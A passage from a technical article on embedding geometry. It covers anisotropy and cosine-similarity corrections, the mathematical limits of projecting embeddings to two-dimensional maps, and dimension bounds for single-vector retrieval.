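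*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) tested a correction to cosine similarity with four image encoders on three art collections. It measured AUC, the probability that a matching pair ranks above a mismatched one. The correction raised AUC by 0.019 to 0.076 when each mismatched pair was the hardest available, and it helped less with random mismatches in all 12 combinations of encoder and collection. The encoder with the least skewed neighbour counts gained least on the hard pairs, but the paper treats this as an association, not proof that hubs were the cause.

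### Crowding into a few directions

Embeddings are anisotropic when they crowd into a few directions, so that even unrelated items have high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we add 10 to the third coordinate of both, their dot product becomes 100 and their squared lengths become 101, so their cosine rises to 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99. The Euclidean distance between them is still √2.

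More generally, take two vectors of length one with cosine x, and add the same component of length c to both, at right angles to them. Their cosine becomes

(x + c²) ÷ (1 + c²).

With c = 10, vectors that were opposite now have a cosine of 0.98, and identical ones have a cosine of 1. All other pairs fall between these values, in the same order as before. A shared component like this makes a cut-off such as 0.8 useless, but it doesn't necessarily harm a search that uses only the order.

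A large coordinate that varies between items can distort cosine similarity more. Suppose the first two coordinates encode meaning and the third reflects something irrelevant, such as text length. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) then have the same meaning but a cosine of −0.8, while (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, 3) have opposite meanings and a cosine of 0.8.

Researchers often measure anisotropy by the average cosine between random pairs of items. IsoScore measures how evenly the variance is spread over all directions, from near 0 (concentrated in a few directions) to 1 (perfectly even). Adding the same vector to every item changes the average cosine but not IsoScore, as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out.

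### From BERT and GPT-2 to current encoders

Interest in the problem grew with early language models. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone. In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel traced much of the effect to a few "rogue dimensions", coordinates so large that they dominate cosine similarity. Other work from 2021 found that the vectors form clusters and are spread more evenly within each cluster than the cone suggests. Work from that year also found that contrastive training spreads the vectors out. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, recounts this history and measures 19 encoders, the newest from 2024. The table shows eight of them.

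| Encoder | Trained for embeddings | Average cosine of random pairs | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Yes | 0.415 | 0.5% |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |

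Embedding models mostly no longer have the dominant coordinates, but some still produce high cosines. The average cosine between random texts is 0.70 in E5-large and 0.02 in all-mpnet-base, so the same score means very different things in the two models.

Isotropy also depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that the model gte-Qwen2 had an IsoScore of 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity. Less evenly spread vectors aren't necessarily worse, since separating texts into a few classes takes only a few directions. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the Llama-based encoders most resistant to anisotropy generally didn't do best on its tests of word meaning.

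### When rank measures beat cosine

Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on all 19 encoders, using seven sets of sentence pairs. He scored each measure by its rank correlation with human labels for the pairs. He called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and nine encoders met this threshold.

The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and by 0.055 on the crowded ones. The 0.055 figure takes the best of several measures each time, which favors the alternatives, but a single rank-based measure still beat cosine by 0.053. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, beat it by 0.028. The tanh formula that Parupudi had proposed earlier did slightly worse than cosine.

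The rank-based measure ranks the coordinates within each vector, then computes Spearman's correlation between the two lists of ranks. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 2, 100) and (1, 3, 2, 100) have a cosine of 0.9996, because the last coordinate accounts for nearly all of the dot product. Their ranks are (3, 1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 2, 4), with a correlation of only 0.2. The largest coordinate counts only as the highest rank, however large it is. Like recos, the measure depends on the choice of axes.

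The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted how much alternatives improved on cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Contrastive training predicted the gain less reliably. Alternatives helped on E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite such training, but not on multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it. Model size didn't explain the gain either, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, also with seven billion parameters, gained 0.004.

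Choosing a different encoder still matters more than choosing a different measure. Cosine's correlation averaged 0.602 on the well-spread encoders and 0.324 on the crowded ones. That difference is about five times the gain from switching to the best alternative measure.

### Correcting the vectors

A developer can also keep cosine and change the vectors, most simply by subtracting the collection's mean vector from every item. This removes a shared component and leaves Euclidean distances between items unchanged, but it doesn't remove a dominant coordinate that varies. It can also mislead if the collection is small or narrow. For example, if the collection contains only (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), subtracting the mean leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so two unrelated items become exact opposites.

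A stronger correction also removes the top principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Parupudi used it to test whether these directions cause cosine's poor results. Removing ten of them from the crowded encoders raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

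That loss can be larger in other tasks. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) removed the top five components from several sets of word vectors and found lower accuracy in several sentence classification tasks. The removed components contained information about grammar, which the classifiers had been using.

Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all the same variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) writes it as

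new vectors = (E − m) U D^(−1/2),

where E holds the original vectors, m is their mean, U rotates them onto their principal components, and D holds the variance along each component. A direction with a variance of 100 shrinks tenfold, and one with a variance of 0.01 grows tenfold. The inverse covariance in Park and colleagues' causal inner product has the same effect. If the directions with little variance contain mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise.

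*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening lowered classification accuracy for all eight models on all seven data sets, by as much as 11 points, but improved some models' results on semantic similarity benchmarks. Whitening can be undone as long as every direction has some variance, so it needn't destroy information. The drop in accuracy probably comes from how the classifiers learn from the rescaled vectors. *Just Rank* (2022) found that whitening and removing top components both greatly improved scores on similarity tasks, but had little effect on other tasks or made the results worse. A developer who tests a correction only on similarity benchmarks could therefore easily choose one that harms the application.

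## How dropping dimensions makes distant points look close

Even if an embedding's distances matched human judgements of meaning exactly, a two-dimensional plot would usually show some items with different meanings close together. The number of such errors depends on the projection method, the number of dimensions it keeps and the shape of the data, and for some data no method can avoid them.

### Linear projections only shrink distances

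An orthogonal projection works like a shadow that falls straight onto a wall. It splits the difference v between two points into a part p that runs along the wall and a part q at right angles to it, and keeps only p. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|v|² = |p|² + |q|², and so |p| ≤ |v|.

Two points can therefore never be farther apart on the screen than in the original space, but the projection can create false neighbours, such as point C in the earlier three-point example.

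A list of nearest neighbours can still lose members. In that example, B stays exactly as far from A as before, but C takes its place as A's nearest neighbour. (Plotting software usually enlarges the picture to fill the page. If it stretches both axes equally, the order of the distances stays the same.)

### What PCA discards

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto directions determined by the data themselves. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA map plots the data along the first two directions.

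Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive principal component analysis both by finding the plane with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points and by finding the plane on which the projected points have the most variance. These are the same plane because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the variance kept and the variance lost add up to a fixed total.

For n points, the squared distances between all pairs add up to n times the sum of squared distances from the mean. Of all orthogonal projections onto a plane, PCA keeps the most variance, so it also keeps the largest total of squared distances between pairs. The share it keeps is the variance of the first two components divided by the total variance.

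That total is a poor guide to how well the map preserves the distance between any two points. Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection concern fraud, and along one direction they lie 5 units from all the others. The variance in that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 = 0.25. In each of two other directions, the documents vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 (variance 0.36). If no other direction has more variance, PCA keeps those two and drops the one that separates fraud reports from the rest. A fraud report and an ordinary document are at least 5 units apart in the embedding, but typically about 1.2 units apart on the map.

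PCA discards the directions in which the collection varies least, whether or not those differences matter. It can also keep a direction that has a lot of variance but little meaning. Parupudi found that one coordinate in GPT-2 holds 41% of the variance, so the first axis of a PCA map would probably show little besides that coordinate.

PCA also finds a "best" plane in data that have none. Bandeira and colleagues simulated 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. By chance, the variances along the principal components of such a sample range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The top two components look important beside the others, but together they hold only about 1.2% of the total variance. When the researchers raised the true variance in one direction to 2.5, that direction stood out, but at 1.5 it did not, so with this many points PCA can miss a real difference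 of that size.

### The odds for a random plane

A random plane is a useful baseline because the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. Take two points 1 unit apart in 768 dimensions, and project them onto a plane chosen at random. As Bandeira and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to keeping the plane fixed and choosing the direction of the difference at random. The squared length on the screen is then the sum of the first two squared coordinates of a random vector of length one. It follows a Beta(1, 383) distribution, for which

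probability that the squared length is at most x = 1 − (1 − x)³⁸³.

The average squared length is 2 ÷ 768, so the root-mean-square length is 0.051. The harm comes from variation around this length, because enlarging the picture reverses the general shrinkage. The formula gives a 22% probability that a pair appears at less than half the root-mean-square length (x = 0.25 × 2 ÷ 768 = 0.00065), and a 1% probability that it appears at less than a tenth (x = 0.000026). About 1.8% of pairs appear at more than twice the root-mean-square length.

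A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs. If the points are all nearly the same distance apart, as random points in 768 dimensions are, about 5,000 of those pairs will appear on a two-dimensional map at less than a tenth of the map's typical distance. Someone looking at the map would take them for close neighbours. The table gives the same calculation for projections to other numbers of dimensions.

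| Dimensions kept | Pairs at less than half the root-mean-square length | Pairs at less than a tenth | Expected number among 499,500 pairs at less than a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 8% | 40,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.14% | 700 |
| 10 | 0.9% | almost none | less than 1 |

Two points look close in a projection only if they differ little along every axis it keeps, so each extra axis makes this less likely. In a two-dimensional projection, the chance that two points appear within a given small distance of each other is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. They are therefore about a hundredth as likely to appear within a tenth of the distance.

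A PCA plane increases the typical length but doesn't reduce this variation. If the data form a Gaussian cloud with equal variance along the two axes of the map, 22% of pairs (1 − e^(−0.25)) are again separated on the map by less than half the root-mean-square length, and 1% by less than a tenth of it. If one axis has much more variance than the other, both percentages rise towards those for a single dimension.

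### How many dimensions are enough

With enough dimensions, a random projection preserves every distance fairly well. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved this in 1984. In Bandeira and colleagues' version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, ε is the allowed error, between 0 and 1, and d is the number of dimensions kept. For any n points, there is a linear map into d dimensions that multiplies every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

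d ≥ 4 × ln(n) ÷ (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

If ε is small, the cubic term hardly matters, and the condition is roughly d ≥ 8 × ln(n) ÷ ε². For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, this comes to 8 × 9.21 ÷ 0.04, or about 1,842 dimensions. Including the cubic term raises this to 2,126.

Any set of 10,000 points can be mapped into 1,842 dimensions without changing any squared distance by more than 20%. The proof in the book doesn't establish this because it uses simple upper bounds on the probabilities. Calculated more precisely, the average number of pairs for which a random map exceeds the 20% limit is only about 0.3 out of 50 million. Since this average is below one, at least one such map keeps every pair within the limit. The distances themselves then change by at most about 11%.

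The book's proof takes a random projection and enlarges it to make up for the average shrinkage. In d dimensions, the chance that a given pair breaks the limit is at most 2 ÷ n². There are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair breaks it is at most 1 − 1/n. A random projection therefore works for every pair with a probability of at least 1/n. With 3,189 dimensions instead of 2,126, that probability rises to at least 99.99%.

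The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. Points in a million dimensions need no more than points in 5,000. Doubling the number of points to 20,000 adds only about 139 dimensions to the 1,842. But an embedding with 768 dimensions already has fewer than the lemma requires at this accuracy, so the lemma offers no reduction. (How far a search system can shorten its vectors in practice is a separate question.)

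The lemma is even less help with pictures. For two points and an allowed error of nearly 100%, the formula gives 17 dimensions, although two points always fit on a line. The number it gives is always enough, but it may be more than a particular set needs.

### Why some sets need that many

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that some sets need about as many dimensions as the lemma provides. For nearly every useful combination of n and ε, there is a set of n points for which any map with error ε needs at least a constant times ln(n) ÷ ε² dimensions. This limit also applies to nonlinear maps, which can bend and stretch the space.

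Their difficult sets contain two kinds of vectors. The basis vectors have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each mixed vector combines some of them in equal amounts. For ε = 1/160, a mixed vector combines 100 basis vectors and has length one. Its dot product with a basis vector is 0.1 if that vector is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't. A map that changes squared distances by a factor of at most 1 ± ε can change these dot products by at most 4ε, or 0.025. Anyone with the projected points could therefore work out which 100 basis vectors are in each mixture. The number of possible mixtures is enormous, and a space with too few dimensions doesn't have enough distinguishable arrangements of points to record them all.

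This worst-case result shows that no formula giving much smaller numbers of dimensions can work for every set of points, but it doesn't show that a given collection of text embeddings needs that many. For example, if all the points lie on a plane inside a space of 3,072 dimensions, two dimensions preserve every distance exactly. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant in its bound, so it gives no minimum number of dimensions for 10,000 points at 20% error.

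*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closed the remaining gap between the number of dimensions that is always enough and the number that is sometimes necessary. For n points and an allowed error of ε, the number needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three values: the original number of dimensions, n − 1, and ln(2 + ε²n) ÷ ε². For 10,000 points at 20% error, the logarithm is 6.0, modestly smaller than ln n, which is 9.2.

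Jain's map repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. Each halving adds a small error, and these errors total at most a constant times ε. Unlike a random projection, the map depends on the particular points. It is also linear, so more elaborate methods can save at most a constant factor for preserving all distances in the worst case. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, supplied the construction at the centre of the proof.

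### Too many equal distances

Methods for drawing maps usually aren't designed to preserve every distance, but the plane limits them too. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If A and B are 1 unit apart, only two positions are 1 unit from both, one on each side of the line AB. Those positions are about 1.73 units apart, so only one of them can be used. In general, at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance from one another in d dimensions.

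High-dimensional data often contain many points at nearly equal distances from each other. A two-dimensional map has to make some of these distances much shorter than others. Suppose 1,000 points are all the same distance apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions. If their map is scaled so that the smallest distance is 1, discs of radius ½ around the points don't overlap. If the largest distance is D, all the discs lie in a region at most D + 1 across, whose area can't exceed that of a circle of the same width. So (D + 1)² ≥ 1,000, and D is at least 30.6. Whatever the method, some pair of points on the map will be over 30 times as far apart as another pair, although the original distances were all equal.

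Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, apply PCA to ten clusters of 100 points each. The cluster centres are all 1.41 units apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The centres are therefore seven standard deviations apart, so the clusters are easy to tell apart in the original space. Every plane keeps exactly two ninths of the total squared distance between the centres, so no plane is better than any other. The most even projection puts the centres at the corners of a regular decagon, where adjacent centres are 0.28 apart and opposite ones 0.89. The clusters still have a standard deviation of 0.2, so adjacent ones overlap.

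### Opposite points on the same spot

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that every continuous map from the surface of a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same spot. Continuous maps never separate points that were arbitrarily close together. For example, at any moment, some pair of opposite places on Earth has the same temperature and air pressure, if both vary continuously.

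The version with a circle and a line is easy to prove. Moving a point and its opposite half a turn around the circle swaps them, so the difference between their positions on the line changes sign. That difference must therefore be zero somewhere in between. The proof for a sphere and a plane needs more advanced topology.

Text embeddings of length one lie on a sphere with many more dimensions. That sphere contains ordinary spheres, so the theorem applies to continuous maps of the whole space. A collection of documents is only a finite set of points on the larger sphere, and it may not include the two opposite points that land together. But a similar result holds for dense data on an ordinary sphere of radius 1. Suppose every place on the sphere has a data point within 0.1 of it, and the map doesn't lengthen any distance. The map can then be extended to the whole sphere, still without lengthening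 any distance, so some opposite pair lands on the same spot. The data points nearest to that pair are at most 0.2 apart on the map, although they are at least 1.8 apart on the sphere.

The only way to flatten a globe without making distant points look close is to tear its surface, which separates some points that were neighbours. Most world maps tear it along a line through the Pacific, which puts eastern Siberia and Alaska at opposite edges.

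### Too little room for false neighbours to spread out

Li and Mossel also prove a limit that applies to nearly every point rather than to one pair. Their Proposition 1.1 concerns n points chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where n is at most 2^d. Let f be any map that puts all of them within a circle of radius B, and let g be a number that grows with n, as slowly as one likes. With a probability that approaches 1 as n and d grow, all but a fraction of about 1/g² of the points have a companion that is

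- at least 0.2 away on the sphere, and
- at most 3Bg ÷ √n away on the map.

The proof divides the map into squares. Suppose a map 20 centimetres wide shows a million points, and g = 10. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 squares, each 2 millimetres wide. At most 10,000 points, or 1%, can be alone in a square. The other 99% share a square with another point, which is at most 2.8 millimetres away. On the sphere, random points are so spread out that no two are likely to be within 0.2 of each other, which makes points that share a square on the map false neighbours.

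A distance of 0.2 on this sphere corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, which most people would call close. The distance is so small because the proposition allows up to 2^d points. Among a million random points in 768 dimensions, even the closest pair is about 1.2 apart, with a cosine of about 0.25, so in a set of that size the companions really are unrelated.

The argument about squares works for any data, but the conclusion that the companions are false neighbours depends on the points being random. Real collections contain paraphrases, near-duplicates and documents on the same subject. A good method could put those in the same square, and then sharing a square would be no error. (Li and Mossel's other theorems concern t-SNE in particular.)

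### Keeping only the neighbours

A map might try to show only which points are neighbours and ignore all other distances. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study how many dimensions this takes. They represent the data as a graph with links between neighbouring points. In the strict version of the problem, all linked points must be less than some threshold r apart on the map and all unlinked points at least r apart, so a reader who knows r could recover the links by measuring distances.

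One of their examples, a star-shaped graph, shows the difficulty. Suppose *fruit* is linked to six kinds of fruit, none of them linked to one another. On the map, all six have to lie within r of *fruit*. By the geometry behind Tversky and Hutchinson's limit of five, at least two of them must also lie within r of each other, so they look like neighbours. Hubs, which are common in high-dimensional data, can easily have more than five neighbours that aren't close to one another.

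For larger graphs, Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 Euclidean dimensions, which is about 666 for 10,000 points. But this result counts every possible graph equally, and in a typical one about half of all pairs are linked, so each of the 10,000 points has about 5,000 neighbours. By contrast, lists of nearest neighbours usually have 10 or 50 entries, and an item's neighbours are often neighbours of one another.

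Their results for other spaces are harder to apply to actual maps. They consider any space with a metric and measure its size by its doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls can cover any ball of twice their radius. A plane has a doubling dimension of 3. For most graphs on 10,000 points, the explicit bound requires a doubling dimension of at least about 1.9, so it doesn't rule out a plane. The required dimension exceeds 3 only beyond about a million points.

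Snoeck and colleagues also consider graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours. With 10,000 points and ten neighbours each, their explicit lower bound is about 1.5 dimensions. The star argument gives a stronger bound here, because the ten neighbours of a typical point in a random graph of this kind aren't linked to one another, and a plane has room for only five such neighbours. The theorem mainly adds that the required dimension keeps growing with the number of points, even if the map uses an unusual metric.

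The problem remains when the data forms clusters. Snoeck and colleagues study graphs in which links are more common within groups than between them. The stricter kinds of preservation require a gap between the distances of linked and unlinked points. For these, the number of dimensions needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if every pair within a group is linked. A map may therefore show the groups correctly and still misplace neighbours.

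### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

Most of these limits depend on the points spreading in many directions, which real embeddings may not do. If the data lie exactly on a flat plane, a two-dimensional PCA projection preserves every distance. Such data can't contain four equidistant points or, if links come from a fixed distance threshold, a point linked to six neighbours that aren't linked to each other.

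The text embeddings that Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured had estimated intrinsic dimensions of 11 to 81, well above the two of a screen. Starting with fewer dimensions makes distant points only slightly less likely to look close, because the proportion that do depends mainly on the number of dimensions the screen has. For a random plane in 11 dimensions, the exponent in the probability formula is 4.5, compared with 383 in 768 dimensions. About 19% of equally distant pairs then appear at less than half the root-mean-square length, compared with 22% in 768 dimensions, and 0.8% appear at less than a tenth, compared with 1%.

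Even when data has an intrinsic dimension of two, a flat projection can make distant points look close, because the surface the data lies on may be curved. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral is two-dimensional, but its shadow puts different layers on top of one another. A method that unrolls the sheet avoids this. Points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, and the unrolled map shows only the distance along the sheet. The surface of a sphere is also two-dimensional, but it can't be unrolled, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem every continuous map from it to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same point.

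Snoeck and colleagues cite a 2008 result that data of low doubling dimension fit into a number of Euclidean dimensions proportional to their doubling dimension. The guarantee is weak, because distances may be wrong by a factor that grows with a power of log n, where n is the number of points. A 2003 result shows that some growth is unavoidable, since certain data sets with a fixed doubling dimension can't fit into any Euclidean space without an error factor of about √(log n).

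Snoeck and colleagues leave open the two questions that matter most for maps of real embeddings. The first is how well a low-dimensional space can preserve neighbours when the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. The second is what share of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve when it can't preserve them all. A map that gets 95% of neighbourhoods right would be very useful, and the theorems about perfect preservation don't rule it out.

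### When a projection helps

Dropping dimensions can also remove differences that are irrelevant to a question. Fernández de Córdoba, Reyes Pérez and Sánchez Pérez (2025), in *Mathematical features of semantic projections and word embeddings for automatic linguistic analysis*, give the examples of comparing dog breeds by size and cars by price. Overall closeness mixes these features with all the others, so two breeds can be close in the embedding even if one is much bigger.

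Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, isolate a feature by projecting words onto a line. To build a scale of size, they subtract the vector of *small* from the vector of *large*. The dot product of this difference with the vector of *horse* gives the horse's position on the scale. For animals described by two invented scores, one for size and one for danger, the calculation might look like this, with the horse at (8, 2), the tiger at (7, 9) and the goat at (4, 2):

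| Pair | Full distance | Distance in size | Distance in danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse and tiger | 7.1 | 1 | 7 |
| Horse and goat | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiger and goat | 7.6 | 3 | 7 |

The horse's nearest neighbour is the goat when distance is measured in the full embedding space, but the tiger on the size scale. The tiger is the better answer if the question is about size. It is technically a false neighbour of the horse, but here the projection is meant to produce such neighbours.

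A single distance between two items can't show that they are alike in some ways and different in others. Grand and colleagues point out, for example, that people consider dolphins and alligators similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in how dangerous they are.

The researchers tested the method on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, trained on about 42 billion words and other tokens from the web. They used nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports and cities, and 17 features, such as size, speed, cost and danger. Only some features made sense for a given category, which left 56 combinations. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The researchers set aside four combinations on which people hardly agreed, such as cities by temperature. They report that the projections recovered human judgements across a range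 of categories and features.

The direction of the line depends a good deal on the words that define it. For each feature, the researchers took three words for either end, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine lines joining a word at one end to a word at the other. On average, each line was 57 degrees from the average of the other eight. Lines for different features were 84.5 degrees apart, almost a right angle. The nine lines therefore did share a direction, but a scale based on a single pair of opposites would be rough.

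A feature line keeps only one dimension, which is the case in the table of random projections where distant points are most likely to look close. On the size scale, *wardrobe* could land right beside *horse*. Grand and colleagues compare items within one category, where such closeness causes no confusion.

Fernández de Córdoba and colleagues object to the assumption that a feature follows a straight line at all. On a linear scale, a point halfway between two words must also have a score halfway between theirs, and many real relationships don't work this way. They propose Lipschitz functions instead, which only have to satisfy

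|score of x − score of y| ≤ K × distance between x and y

for some fixed number K. This allows curved scales and doesn't even require vectors, only distances. But for a finite list of different words, any scores at all satisfy the condition if K is large enough. Such a function could reproduce people's ratings of known animals perfectly and still give poor scores to new ones, so it needs a limit on K and enough rated examples. The straight line is cruder, but it needs only a few words for big and small.

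## How many dimensions a search system needs

Like a map, an embedding can have too few dimensions for what it represents. A search system may use 1,000 dimensions to represent millions of documents, and it should rank the right documents first for every query that people might type. It can get most distances wrong as long as the top of the list is right, so the limits on search differ from the limits on preserving distances.

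### One vector per document

The embedding search described earlier is called single-vector retrieval because each document and each query has one vector. The system ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query vector and returns the k highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a collection has four documents, and a different pair of them is relevant to each of six queries. In the table, 1 means the document is relevant to the query.

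| Query | A | B | C | D | Possible in two dimensions | Query vector in three dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | (0, 0, −1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | (0, 0, 1) |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | (0, 1, 0) |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | (0, −1, 0) |

If each vector has two numbers and length one, the documents lie on a circle, and the two closest to any query are always next to each other. If four documents are in the order A, B, C, D around the circle, no query can have A and C, or B and D, as its two closest documents. Changing the order only changes which two pairs are excluded.

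A third dimension solves the problem. A can go at (1, 1, 1), B at (1, −1, −1), C at (−1, 1, −1) and D at (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3. The first query vector then gives A and B a score of 0.58 and C and D a score of −0.58, and the other five do the same for their pairs.

The number of dimensions a search system needs depends on which documents are relevant to which queries. This can be recorded in a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus where the document is relevant and a minus where it isn't. The sign rank of this table is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same signs. If the system scores documents by taking dot products of vectors with d coordinates, its table of scores has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The sign rank is therefore the number of dimensions needed to score every relevant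 document above zero and every other document below it.

### Five dimensions for every pair

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) originally used sign rank to argue that a search system with short vectors can't return every combination of documents. The latest version keeps that proof only in an appendix, because the sign rank for all sets of k documents depends on k and not on the size of the collection. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to return any set of k documents.

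For k = 2, give document number t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). A query vector is then a list of five coefficients, and its dot product with the document is the value of a polynomial at t. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, use the coefficients of

−(t − 2.5) × (t − 3.5) × (t − 6.5) × (t − 7.5).

This polynomial is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. The same method works for any other pair, because picking out two documents takes at most four sign changes, and a degree-four polynomial can have that many. Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a billion documents.

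The scores are impractical, however. Documents 3 and 7 score about 3.9, document 5 scores −14 and document 100 scores about −81 million. Once every vector is scaled to length one, relevant and irrelevant documents may have almost equal scores. The usual measure of the gap between them is the margin, m. Each relevant document must score at least m above a cut-off, and every other document at least m below it.

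For 10,000 documents and k = 2, Bangachev and colleagues' formula guarantees a margin of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so rounding could erase the margin. A better arrangement in five dimensions may exist, but a bound proved by Weller and colleagues limits any arrangement's margin to at most 0.03.

In *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?*, Okajima and Yoshida (2026) study the result for vectors stored at limited precision. With b bits per coordinate and d coordinates, only 2^(b × d) different vectors exist. Two documents with the same vector always have the same score, so a system can't retrieve one without the other. At a fixed precision, the number of dimensions therefore has to grow with the collection.

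### What a margin costs

Weller and colleagues' bound comes from packing balls into a space. Suppose every set of k documents has its own query vector, and relevant documents always score at least 2γ higher than the rest. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

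number of sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

A million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. For a score gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

The last two figures are misleading, because no number of dimensions can produce that gap. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the gap can't exceed about 1 ÷ √k if every set of k documents in a large collection must be retrievable. This limit is about 0.1 for sets of 100 and 0.03 for sets of 1,000.

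Bangachev and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin is proportional to k × log(n ÷ k), where n is the number of documents and k is the number each query should return. When each query should return two documents, going from a million documents to a billion raises the number of dimensions by only about half. Their proof starts with an arrangement in many more dimensions and reduces it with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, applied so that the number of possible queries doesn't matter.

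The theorem describes how the required number of dimensions grows, but it doesn't give a usable vector length. The constants in its proof give about seven million dimensions for retrieving every pair from 10,000 documents with half the best margin. In fact, 10,001 dimensions are always enough for the full margin.

### Optimising the vectors directly

These theorems don't show whether training can find a good arrangement. Weller and colleagues tested this without any text or neural network. They started with random vectors for a set of documents and for every possible pair of them, then adjusted the vectors directly to reduce the InfoNCE loss. They added documents until the optimisation could no longer retrieve every pair correctly. With 4 dimensions it failed at 10 documents, with 10 dimensions at 36, with 20 at 120 and with 45 at 626.

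A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to longer vectors, it predicts failure at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and at 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the longest current embeddings can't represent all combinations at web scale. But 4,096 is about 90 times the largest number of dimensions they tested, and the curve has no theoretical basis.

The result also depends on the loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query and document separately. With t as an adjustable scale, it adds up

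- log(1 + exp(−t × score)) for each relevant document, and
- log(1 + exp(t × score)) for each irrelevant one.

If the total loss is below log 2, every document's score is on the correct side of zero, because a single misplaced document would add at least log 2. InfoNCE doesn't guarantee this when a query has several relevant documents. In Weller and colleagues' version, the loss can get close to zero even if only one of the two relevant documents scores high.

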